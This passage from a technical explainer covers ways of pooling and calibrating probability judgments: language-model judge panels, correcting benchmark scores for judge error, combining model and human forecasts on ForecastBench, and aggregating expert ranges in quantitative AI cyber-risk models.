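|---|---|---|---|
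| Majority vote | 80.0% | 0.108 | 0.16 |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 80.0% | 0.104 | 0.16 |
| Best fuser (Qwen3-235B) | 86.3% | 0.064 | 0.12 |
| Worst fuser (GPT-4o) | 49.7% | 0.441 | 0.44 |

Weighting votes by stated confidence achieved almost nothing, probably because the judges were nearly all very confident. Qwen3-235B overruled the majority on 46 pairs and was right on 34 of them, which is unlikely to be luck, even allowing for its being the best of the 12 fusers tested. GPT-4o overruled the majority on 118 pairs and was right on six.

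Only four of the 12 fusers were more accurate than the majority vote, and only those four had a lower ECE. A fuser is another judge that has seen the others' work, and it can be as overconfident as any of them. To find out whether a particular fuser helps, the evaluator needs to compare it with the majority vote on marked answers.

### Better probabilities from the same verdicts

Kohli's nine judges provided about as much information as two independent judges, and adding judges barely improved their majority vote. Adding judges might still improve a calibrated probability, because that is a different target from a majority vote.

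Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and an independent second judge is right 70% of the time. When they disagree, the evaluator should side with the first judge, so the second one never changes the verdict. Accuracy stays at 80%. But the second judge does change the probability:

| | Share of answers | Chance that the first judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| The judges agree | 62% | 90% |
| The judges disagree | 38% | 63% |

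Using these probabilities instead of 80% for every answer improves the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.143. The evaluator can also use them to decide which answers to send to a person.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* proves a general version of this. If the evaluator knew the true probability for every pattern of votes, adding a judge could never worsen the expected Brier score or log loss, because the evaluator could ignore the new judge's votes. The proof is sound despite any problems with the experiments. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the new judge's value from limited labels, and a judge that mostly repeats the others may add more estimation error than information. Existing studies don't show when adding a judge to a large panel of language models does more good than harm.

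### People as judges

Human graders also make mistakes and disagree, so the evaluator has to decide what "correct" means before calibrating the judges. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, but when the question is whether a reply is helpful, the target might be the majority opinion or the share of people who would say yes.

These targets require different probabilities. Suppose 60% of people would call a reply helpful. The panel's probability should be 60% if the target is that share, but close to 100% if the target is the majority opinion of a very large group. For smaller groups, the probability of a "helpful" majority is lower. A majority of three random graders would call the reply helpful only 65% of the time, and a majority of fifteen would do so 79% of the time.

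When the target is the share, Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of models like their 32 would be worth at most 2.4 to 4.0 randomly chosen people, and that the 32 had already reached 94% to 96% of that limit. An evaluator who wants to measure people's disagreement would therefore gain more from adding a few people than from adding more models.

An evaluator can combine people and models by treating each person as a judge with their own track record. Equal votes are simpler and sometimes good enough. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), two people and one model decided by majority vote which skills an employer asked for in a job advertisement, so the model's vote mattered only when the people disagreed.

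Equal votes, or weights that assume independence, go wrong when there are many models. Suppose two people who are each 90% accurate reject an answer, and five models that are each 80% accurate accept it. If all seven err independently, the answer has a 93% chance of being correct. If the five models are copies of one another, the chance is 5%. A safer method is to pool the models first and then fit one weight for the models as a group and another for the people:

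logit(q) = a × (models' pooled log-odds) + b × (people's summed log-odds) + c

The known answers for this fit can't come from the same people, because those people would then always appear to be right. The evaluator needs to either use a stronger reference, such as answers from experts who discuss each case, or compare each person with the consensus of the others.

Panel size also affects the results of studies that test whether a model can replace a human grader. *AltRA-Test* (2026) shows that replacing one of k human graders with a model changes the average disagreement between pairs of graders by 2/k times the difference between model–human and human–human disagreement. For example, suppose people disagree with each other on 20% of items and with the model on 35%. Replacing one person with the model raises average disagreement to 30% in a panel of three, but only to 22% in a panel of fifteen.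 The model disagrees with people equally often in both cases, so evaluators should compare models on panels of the same size.

### Carrying errors into a benchmark score

Benchmarks often report the share of answers that a judge accepts. If the judge makes mistakes, this share is usually wrong, and marking more answers won't fix it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

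true score = (share accepted − f)/(s − f)

Here s is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of incorrect answers it accepts. The evaluator estimates both from answers that people have marked. The same formula works for a panel's majority verdict.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If it accepts 66% of a model's answers, the corrected score is (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 60%. For this judge, the raw acceptance rate is too high for any model whose true score is below 75% and too low for any model above that, so benchmarks that use the raw rate make models look more alike than they are.

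The uncertainty grows as well, because s and f are estimates. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

[A(1−A)/n + (1−θ)² f(1−f)/m₀ + θ² s(1−s)/m₁]/(s−f)²

where A is the share accepted, θ is the corrected score, n is the number of answers that the judge marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers that people marked. With 1,000 answers from the model and 100 human marks of each kind, the 95% interval is 60% ± 10 points. Ignoring the judge's errors would give 66% ± 3 points, which doesn't even contain the corrected score. Having the judge mark a million answers would only narrow the correct interval to ± 8 points.

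Without the judge, 200 human marks on randomly chosen answers from the model would have given a narrower interval, about ± 7 points. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested how often a judge fails to help in this way. They had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which adds images.

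An accurate judge didn't always reduce the number of human labels needed. 84% of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers were right, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as marking the answers directly. When GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, 89% of its verdicts were right, and using it cut the number of labels by about 30%. When most answers are correct, a judge can be accurate by accepting nearly everything, but then s − f is small and the correction magnifies every error.

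Choi and colleagues also tried using the evaluated model's confidence to choose which answers people should mark. With 200 marks, the typical error in GPT-5.5's score was 2.5 points when the researchers sampled each confidence group in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when they took equal numbers from each. Simple random sampling would give about 2.8 points, so the gain from proportional sampling is modest, but the method works even if the confidence is badly calibrated.

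Errors in the human marks also need correcting. If the graders wrongly mark 5% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, applying the same formula again with s = 0.95 and f = 0.05 turns a score of 60% into 61% and a score of 95% into 100%. A model that scores 95% on such a benchmark might therefore be making no mistakes. If the graders' error rates are uncertain, the final interval should also widen to reflect that.

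### When the evaluated model or the task changes

A correction fitted to one model's answers may be wrong for another's, even if the judges haven't changed. The simplest cause is a different base rate of correct answers. With the judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, an accepted answer has a 75% chance of being correct if the model is right half of the time, and a 92% chance if the model is right 80% of the time. An evaluator who applies the weaker model's correction to the stronger model will underrate the stronger one.

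The score correction still works after this kind of change because the judge's acceptance rates are the same for both models. Lee and colleagues recommend it partly because several rival methods become biased when the calibration set has a different share of correct answers. To correct individual probabilities, the evaluator adds the change in the base rate's log-odds to each probability's log-odds. Here that multiplies the odds of 3 to 1 by 4, giving 12 to 1, or 92%.

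A change in the acceptance rates is much worse. Suppose the better model's wrong answers are also more persuasive, and the judge accepts 60% of them instead of 30%. The judge will then accept 84% of the model's answers, and the old correction will give a score of 90% when the true score is 80%. You can't detect this error from the verdicts alone, because the judge would also accept 84% of the answers from a model with a true score of 90% and less persuasive mistakes.

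*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera et al., 2025) found a large change of this sort. It compared model judges with people on 631 debate speeches, each rated from 1 to 5 by 15 people. Qwen-72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, much as people did. It gave speeches written by GPT-2, an old language model, about 1.5, almost two points below people's ratings, though it still ranked the sources in roughly the same order. An evaluator who calibrated this judge on the human speeches would have found little to correct, and would then have badly underrated the GPT-2 speeches.

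A good calibration score on the old data can hide this weakness. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 20 models on scientific questions and found that many gave almost the same confidence to every answer. A judge that always gives 80% looks perfectly calibrated on answers that are correct 80% of the time, but it is off by 20 points on a new model that is right 60% of the time. Plotting the spread of the judge's probabilities reveals the problem before the judge is used on a new model.

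The evaluator can check for some warning signs without new marks. They can compare the old and new answers on how often the judges disagree, how often the judges' replies are unreadable, and how many cases have a vote pattern that was rare or absent in the calibration set. They can also rewrite some of the new answers, as Shin and Sala do, to test whether the judges have become more sensitive to style. A large difference is a reason to stop using the old curve, but the lack of one is little evidence that the curve still holds, as the example of the persuasive model shows.

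The more reliable check is to have people mark a small random sample of the new answers and compare the panel's average probability with the share that are correct. Suppose the panel's average is 85% but the share of correct answers has fallen to 75%. A standard test at the 5% level will detect the drop about half the time with 50 marked answers, three quarters of the time with 100 and 95% of the time with 200. When a benchmark compares several models, each model needs its own sample, because a judge that is lenient towards one model can reverse the ranking.

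If the check fails, the evaluator can also use the new marks to correct the curve. With 50 or 100 marks, refitting only the intercept is usually best, because refitting the slope takes more data. Until the evaluator has enough data to refit the slope, a panel whose judges have started to accept bad answers will remain overconfident about the answers it scores highest.

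## Pooling forecasts made by language models

Forecasting is a good test of pooling because each question eventually resolves, the judges can't know the answer when they forecast, and people can forecast the same events. One question on ForecastBench, a public benchmark for comparing models with people, was whether an AI cyberattack would be widely blamed for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025.

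Waiting for forecast questions to resolve is slow, so researchers often use questions about events that have already happened and try to hide everything published after a chosen date. Some later information still gets through. For example, a search for "Google stock price analysis" can return a page that reveals a later share price. *AIA Forecaster* estimates that about 1.65% of its search results leaked later information. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, found a similar rate of 1.5% among the results that reached the model, but 14 of the 76 questions that involved a web search had at least one suspected leak. Leaked answers make forecasts both confident and right, so a correction fitted to these questions could make forecasts too extreme on questions that are still open.

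### Repeated runs and different models

An evaluator can build a panel by asking one model the same question many times or by asking several models once each. Suppose a forecast's squared error has three unrelated parts: 40 units from mistakes that all models share, 30 from mistakes specific to one model, and 30 from the luck of a single run, such as which articles the model found. Averaging ten runs of one model reduces only the part due to luck, so the squared error is 40 + 30 + 3, or 73. Averaging one run from each of ten models also reduces the part specific to each model, which brings the squared error down to 40 + 3 + 3, or 46.

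*AIA Forecaster*, published in November 2025, describes a system that runs ten agents, each of which searches the news separately and gives a probability. On 498 ForecastBench questions, one run picked at random had a Brier score of 0.1182. The mean of ten runs scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and the mean without the highest and lowest runs 0.1142.

The choice of rule barely mattered because the runs were close together. Averaging improves the Brier score by the judges' disagreement, D, so these scores imply that a typical run was about 6 points from the average. (A second random draw of single runs scored 0.1199, which would make it 8 points.) People who forecast the same questions disagreed more, and for the general public the rule mattered a lot:

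| Panel | Forecasts per question | Brier score, mean | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of the AIA system | 10 | 0.1140 | 0.1138 |
| Superforecasters | about 8 | 0.1123 | 0.1110 |
| General public | about 49 | 0.1586 | 0.1450 |

The researchers tested how many runs are enough on a larger set of 1,610 questions, which covered 322 prediction markets at five dates each. The score improved sharply from one run to five and only modestly from five to fifteen, as expected, since five runs already remove 80% of the error that comes from luck.

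Murphy also averaged five runs of one model. This lowered log loss from 0.25 for a single run to 0.20 on questions from prediction markets, but didn't change it on questions generated from data series.

One of Murphy's examples shows how runs can produce different forecasts. After President Trump ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, the model had to forecast whether WorldAtlas.com would display "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One of the five runs found that the site uses fixed map images, predicted that updating them would take years, and cut its forecast from 65% to 28%. The other four runs missed this, and the site didn't make the change. A plain average gives the best-informed run only a fifth of the weight.

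It is tempting to have another model read all the runs and rescue discoveries like this one. *AIA Forecaster* tested three versions of the idea:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Plain mean | 0.1140 |
| A model finds the disagreements and searches for facts to settle them | 0.1125 |

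The first two did worse than the mean because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The third used new evidence and replaced the mean only when the model was highly confident in its revision. Murphy also found that combining the forecasts with a language model was worse than averaging them. Most of the models that merged other judges' verdicts in Tian and colleagues' test had the same problem.

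The AIA system scored 0.1230 without search. Searching improved the score by 0.009, about twice as much as going from one run to ten. Averaging does not add news that all ten runs lack.

### Correcting forecasts that hedge

The AIA researchers then multiplied the log-odds of the pooled forecast by √3, or 1.73. This moves forecasts away from 50%, turning 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. The Brier score fell from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger improvement than averaging had produced. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 60% and 80% and between 20% and 40%.

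The factor is the limit that Neyman and Roughgarden derived for a large panel of calibrated experts. Their guarantee doesn't apply to ten runs of one system, and *AIA Forecaster* adopted the factor mainly to avoid fitting one to its own test questions. The factor helped because the forecasts were too moderate. The paper describes models that forecast 60% when the evidence supports 85%, or 95% when the outcome is certain, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. The researchers suspect that training on human ratings teaches models to hedge.

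Averaging also makes forecasts more moderate, but that can't explain most of the underconfidence here. By the earlier formula, pooling these runs lowered overconfidence by 2D, or about 0.01. If a pooled 70% should have been 81%, as the correction implies, the pool is underconfident by 0.045 on the same measure. The individual runs must therefore have been underconfident already.

The researchers also tried fitting the correction, either to the other questions in the benchmark or to an older collection of forecasting questions:

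| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted to the same benchmark | Fitted to older questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling of the mean | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremized log-odds pool | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Any rising curve | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

A Platt curve fitted to the older questions corrected in the right direction but kept only about half of the gain, and the flexible curve kept almost none. An evaluator without resolved questions of the right kind might do better with a modest fixed factor than with a curve fitted to other data.

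Human forecasts also needed extremizing, though the best factor was lower for the superforecasters' median (1.72) than for the AIA system (2.27). The system and the superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable before extremizing, but the system scored better afterward, even when both used the superforecasters' best factor. The published score for the complete system, which includes the searching supervisor, is also 0.1076, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds once the forecasts are extremized.

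### Pairs of weaker models

*Two Heads Are Better Than One*, published in September 2026, compares combined forecasts from pairs of language models with those of a more accurate single model. It uses ForecastBench forecasts by 70 models, sorted into 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 models that all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. The most accurate model in each group is the benchmark, and the study combines every possible pair of the others. For each of the 1,121 pairs, it fits weights on half of the questions and scores the combined forecast on the other half.

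| Rule | Groups where some pair matches or beats the benchmark | Pairs that match or beat it | Pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 8 of 16 | 6% | 66% |
| Plain log-odds pool | 8 of 16 | 5% | 61% |
| Log-odds pool, fitted weights | 8 of 16 | 7% | 91% |
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 11 of 16 | 28% | 96% |

Recalibrating one weaker model was less effective. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the benchmark in 7 of the 16 groups (44%), but it matched or beat the best pair in only 2 (12.5%).

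The fitted linear pool's lead over the other rules may be weaker evidence for averaging probabilities than it looks, because the pool's weights don't have to add up to one. In one group, the best pair's weights are 0.45 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.23 for Mistral Large. When both models forecast 90%, the pool gives 61%, and when both forecast 50%, it gives 34%. It lowers every forecast by about a third, which helps if the models' probabilities for "yes" tend to be too high. The fitted log-odds pool can't make this correction because it has no intercept, so two forecasts of 50% stay at 50% whatever the weights. In this group, the linear pool beat it on all 28 pairs.

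In the five groups where the study reports the most notable gains, the best linear pair's weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.79. In seven groups that consist mostly of newer models, they add up to about one. Much of the linear pool's advantage therefore probably comes from correcting a bias towards "yes" in older models, and a log-odds pool with an intercept might do as well.

The comparison also favours the pairs in other ways. Their weights correct their forecasts, without a matching correction for the benchmark model. The study picks the best of about 70 pairs per group by their results on the test questions, while the best recalibrated model is chosen from far fewer candidates. Pairing can still help, since 66% of pairs were at least as good as both of their members when combined with a plain mean, which needs no fitting. But an evaluator who has to choose a pair beforehand should expect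 a worse result than 11 out of 16.

Adding more models hardly helped. The fitted linear pool matched or beat the benchmark in 12 groups with three models and in 11 with four or five. One reason may be that strong models make similar mistakes. *Two Heads* cites Aitchison and colleagues (2026), who found that frontier models' forecasts can be highly correlated, and that somewhat weaker but more distinctive models can add more to a panel.

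*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) measured this overlap by having six models answer 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket without searching. The correlation between the models' squared errors averaged 0.42 on older events and 0.62 on events after the Claude models' assumed training cutoffs. At a correlation of 0.62, the earlier formula would make six models worth about 1.5 independent ones. This is only a rough guide, because squared errors are also correlated when an event surprises everyone.

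Combining a model's forecast with a market price can help more than combining it with another model's forecast. On the 1,610 market questions, the AIA system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111, where lower is better. A weighted average with a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106, better than either alone. On 76 easier questions, the system scored 0.075 and the market price 0.097, and including the price made the system's score slightly worse.

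### A different correction for each source

Applying one correction to all questions can make forecasts worse for a whole class of them. ForecastBench includes questions such as whether a chess player's rating will be at least 1% higher on a later date. Murphy puts the base rate for these at 1%. If a model correctly forecasts 1%, a Platt curve fitted to all questions, with a slope of 0.6 and no intercept, raises the forecast to 6%.

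In an April 2026 study, Murphy gives each source of questions its own intercept but uses the same slope for all of them. For a model that forecast without searching, a single curve for all sources lowered the score by 0.2 points, while separate intercepts raised it by 3.5. For the main system, which did search, separate intercepts raised the score by 2.3 points.

These gains are less convincing than they look, because the score was 100 × (1 − |p − y|), which is not a proper scoring rule. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% earns 58 points on average and one who says 100% earns 70. A correction that makes forecasts too extreme can therefore raise the score. The revised version of the study, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, bases its score on the mean Brier score and reports no clear overall gain from recalibrating the main system.

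Murphy reports that forecasts tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of data series that includes temperatures. In the main system, however, a simple statistical method makes the DBnomics forecasts without the language model, so this difference is weaker evidence about language models than it seems. Correcting both errors would require a separate slope for each source, not just a separate intercept, and enough resolved questions to fit each slope.

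### Are language models overconfident forecasters?

Studies disagree on whether language models are overconfident or hedge too much. Nel (2025), as summarised by Li and colleagues, found frontier models systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, and mostly less accurate than the base rate. The AIA researchers found that models hedge too much. An evaluator would temper the pool if they trusted Nel's result, but extremize it if they trusted the AIA result.

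Access to news seems to be part of the answer. In August 2025 the AIA researchers ran their system on live prediction markets, with and without search. On the 64 markets that closed within days, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. A forecaster's own probabilities always imply an expected Brier score of 0.25 or lower, so 0.361 means that the forecasts without search were badly overconfident. A model whose knowledge stops a year before the question may be confident about facts that have since changed. On ForecastBench, however, the same system hedged too much when it could search.

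Lack of search doesn't always have this effect. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the more recent Polymarket questions, better than the base rate's 0.216, and Li and colleagues, who tested them, describe their forecasts as hedged. The smallest model in the study, Qwen 7B, scored 0.234, worse than the base rate.

A model's score also depends on the subject of the questions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, though there were only 34 geopolitics questions. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, scored 0.229 on the same 34. Overconfidence usually grows as questions get harder, so two studies with different mixtures of questions could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

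A bias towards "yes" can also look like overconfidence. If a model gives 80% for events that happen 60% of the time and 40% for events that happen 20% of the time, its high forecasts look overconfident and its low ones look underconfident. A researcher would call the model overconfident after testing it on questions where it mostly gives 80%. The right correction is to lower every forecast, because moving them all towards one half would make the low ones worse.

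Reusing one forecasting system's factor for another therefore makes little sense. Multiplying log-odds by √3 helped a system that had been given news articles, but it would turn an overconfident 90% forecast into 98%. This is a particular concern when models replace human risk experts on questions that recent news can't settle.

### How the pools compare with people

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best system is from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. As recently as mid-April, superforecasters clearly led Cassi on the benchmark's main index, by 70.9 to 67.9.

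Cassi's system now ranks above the superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction markets, and is the first to do so. In preliminary results, 17 submissions rank above the superforecasters on questions generated from data series. Models are well suited to these questions because looking up a lot of data and working out base rates helps answer them.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the benchmark uses estimates of how they would have done on later questions. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that these estimates become less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

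The leading bots also pool forecasts from several models. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse their reasoning and write the final forecast. Torchcast, whose three entries led the preliminary ranking, combines models it trained itself with commercial ones. Cassi's last step resembles the method that did worse than a plain mean in the AIA and Murphy tests. This step may work better when the forecasts come from different models, but the whole system's high rank doesn't show that it helps.

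## Combining expert ranges in quantitative risk models

Some harms are too complicated to forecast as a single number, so risk analysts split them into parts. Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt 20 ransomware attacks a year on small companies, 5% of the attempts succeed, and a successful attack costs the victim $400,000. The expected damage is 50 × 20 × 0.05 × $400,000, or $20 million a year.

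*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI. It splits the chance of success further into a probability for each step an attacker must complete, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there, and multiplies these probabilities. It estimates the risk from attackers without AI and from attackers with an AI system of a given ability. The difference is the risk that AI adds.

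Few of these numbers come directly from data. Attackers don't publish their failures, victims often hide attacks to protect their reputation, and sources give widely different figures for the same statistic. An experiment can measure how much an existing AI system helps novices, but nobody can run one on a state intelligence service or on a system that doesn't exist yet. Experts therefore must supply many of the numbers, and they usually give a range as well as a best guess.

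### Averaging endpoints or distributions

Suppose two experts estimate the share of attackers who complete one step. Expert A gives a 90% range of 5 to 15%, and expert B gives 30 to 50%. The analyst can average the two lower ends and the two upper ends, which gives 17.5 to 32.5%. Or the analyst can fit a distribution to each range and average the distributions, which is called a linear pool. If both distributions are normal, the pool's 90% range is about 6 to 48%.

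Averaging the endpoints gives an interval from 17.5% to 32.5%, which excludes both experts' central estimates, 10% and 40%. This interval represents a fairly confident belief that the share is near 25%, which neither expert holds. The pooled distribution has two peaks and assigns only about a 6% probability to the same interval.

Both methods give a mean of 25%, so an analyst who needs only the expected share can use either. The choice matters a great deal when estimating the chance of exceeding a limit. The linear pool gives a 25% chance that the share is above 40%, while a normal distribution fitted to the averaged endpoints gives about 0.05%.

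Averaging endpoints is a form of quantile averaging, which averages the experts' 5th percentiles, their 10th percentiles and so on. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler showed in 2013 that quantile averaging tends to produce a narrower distribution than the linear pool. Krüger proves a related result for forecasters whose actual continuous ranked probability scores match their expected scores on average. By this score, both methods produce an underconfident combined forecast, but quantile averaging never produces more uncertainty than the linear pool. Quantile averaging doesn't preserve full calibration either.

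That favors quantile averaging if the experts are well calibrated, but experts' ranges are usually too narrow. In the earlier panel, each of the five judges states a standard deviation of 6 points but is typically off by 10. If their forecasts are all normal distributions, averaging the quantiles still gives a standard deviation of 6 points, however much the judges disagree.

| Correlation of errors | Typical error of the panel's average | Stated by averaged endpoints | Stated by averaged distributions |
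|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.6 | 8.2 points | 6.0 points | 8.2 points |
| 0.9 | 9.6 points | 6.0 points | 6.6 points |

Averaging endpoints works for this panel only if the judges' errors are nearly uncorrelated. Experts on AI risk read the same reports and look at the same benchmarks, so a low correlation seems unlikely. Averaging distributions is the safer default, though at a correlation of 0.9 neither method comes close to being calibrated.

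### What happened when people gave ranges

*Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* (Park and Budescu, 2015) uses data from earlier experiments to test several ways of combining ranges. In one experiment, bank traders and finance students gave 90% ranges for facts such as the length of the Orinoco. Individual ranges contained the right answer 33% of the time for general knowledge questions and 22% of the time for economics and finance questions.

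Averaging the endpoints of up to 64 people's ranges, or taking the median of each endpoint, helped only a little. With large groups, using the lowest lower end and the highest upper end produced ranges that contained nearly every correct answer but were too wide to be useful. The best compromise was the quartile method, which takes the lower quartile of the lower ends and the upper quartile of the upper ends. In a second experiment, with 80% ranges, endpoint averaging never captured more than 65% of the correct answers, while the quartile method captured 81.5% with groups of eight.

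The quartile method needs at least four experts and doesn't account for the confidence level the analyst wants. It came close to 80% because of how overconfident these students were and how much they disagreed. With calibrated experts, it would produce an underconfident combined range.

Park and Budescu also tested what they call probability averaging, with mixed results. But the formula they print averages the midpoints and combines the individual widths, with no term for the distance between midpoints. For experts A and B it gives 17 to 33%, almost the same as averaging the endpoints. If they calculated it this way, we can learn little about the linear pool from their results.

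### Weighting experts by their record

All of these methods treat experts equally. The classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book, weights experts by their performance on test questions from their own field. Each expert first gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each of these questions, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows but the expert doesn't.

For a calibrated expert, 5% of the answers fall below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. If sᵢ is the share that actually falls in each part, pᵢ is the share that should and N is the number of questions, the analyst calculates

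2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is roughly the chance that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly. With ten questions, it looks like this:

| Answers below, in the lower part, in the upper part, above | Ranges that contain the answer | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 4, 1 | 9 of 10 | 0.68 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
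| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 2 of 10 | 0.000005 |

The expert's weight is this accuracy score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst then uses the weights in a linear pool. Because the accuracy score falls so steeply, a badly overconfident expert can't offset a low one by giving narrow ranges, and one or two experts often get most of the weight.

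Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that the early evidence for the method came from testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke responded in 2017 by cross-validating 33 studies, setting the weights on 80% of the test questions and scoring the combined estimates on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

The measure of success was accuracy multiplied by information. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted pools scored about three quarters as high on accuracy as the equally weighted pools, but they scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative. This is an argument for equal weights when an analyst's main worry is overconfidence.

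Good test questions about AI risk are also hard to find. An analyst could ask about last year's ransomware payments, but an expert who knows those figures may be no better at predicting what a more capable AI system would change.

### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is designed to improve experts' answers before an analyst combines them. Experts first answer alone, then see one another's answers, discuss the reasons, and answer again in private. They don't have to agree, because the analyst combines the second answers mathematically.

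For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two ends. Letting experts choose the confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence, but the analyst then has to convert the ranges to a common level before comparing them. For example, an expert who is 70% sure that a value lies between 5% and 15% has a 90% range of about 2% to 18%, if the distribution is normal.

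Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the protocol in a two-hour pilot workshop. They asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group succeeds in making and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI. For each of five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, the experts estimated the chance if that task was the hardest the group's AI system could solve. The fastest human teams had taken from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve these tasks.

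The experts put the chance at 30 to 35% with the AI systems of the time, and at 40 to 65% with a system that could solve the hardest tasks. The width of that last range is mostly due to a split between two discussion groups. Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so an AI system that solved hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are tidy and real malware development isn't. These are the answers for the fourth task:

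| | First estimates | Second estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion reduced the differences within each group but widened the gap between the groups from 18 points to 25. An analyst who had invited only group A would have pooled three answers near 58% and seen little disagreement. With so few people, part of the gap could be chance, but the gap is still a good reason to run at least two groups separately. The linear pool gets much of its width from disagreement, so discussion can narrow the pooled range without reducing the error.

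Discussion also has clear benefits. On the first task, one expert answered 75% when everyone else said 35% or less, then lowered that to 30% after the discussion. Murray and colleagues later excluded two experts for misunderstanding the question.

### One number in the cyber risk models

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published nine risk models, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. One of them covers ransomware attacks on small companies. A single number in it, such as the chance that attackers complete a particular step, goes through five stages:

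1. The researchers match the step to Cybench or to BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, and choose five tasks of increasing difficulty.
2. They ask each expert what the chance would be if a given task were the hardest that the attackers' AI system could solve.
3. The expert gives a best guess, a range and a confidence level. Suppose the answer is 30%, with 90% confidence that the truth is between 20 and 45%.
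4. A program fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to this answer. A beta distribution with parameters of about 11 and 25 peaks at 30% and has a 90% range of roughly 19 to 44%.
5. A simulation picks an expert at random, draws one value for every number in the model from that expert's distributions, and multiplies them to get the annual damage. It repeats this many times.

The ransomware model has ten such numbers, so each expert owes 50 estimates per round. The researchers asked 43 experts, and nine agreed.

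The last stage amounts to an equally weighted linear pool of the experts' distributions for total damage. Using one expert for a whole run is better than averaging the experts at every step. Suppose expert A gives each of three steps a 20% chance of success and expert B gives each 60%. The chances that all three steps succeed are then 0.8% for A and 21.6% for B, which average 11.2%. Averaging the experts first gives 40% per step and only 6.4% overall, because it ignores that B is more pessimistic than A at every step.

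For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as attempts per year, the researchers use the PERT distribution, a version of the beta distribution. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, m the peak and b the highest value. A best guess of 20 attempts with limits of 5 and 95 gives a mean of 30.

Overconfidence can therefore lower the estimated risk itself. If another expert has the same best guess but limits of 15 and 30, the mean falls to 21. Murray and colleagues think something like this contributed to an odd result in two of the nine models, where access to the best AI systems of October 2025 reduced the expected damage. The estimates for these models came from simulated experts, who often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline they were shown. They also argued that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, so the ranges don't fully explain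 the result.

### Human and simulated experts

The simulated experts were five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each told to answer as a cybersecurity specialist with a different background. Human experts gave estimates only for the small-company ransomware model, so the simulated and human experts can be compared only on that model.

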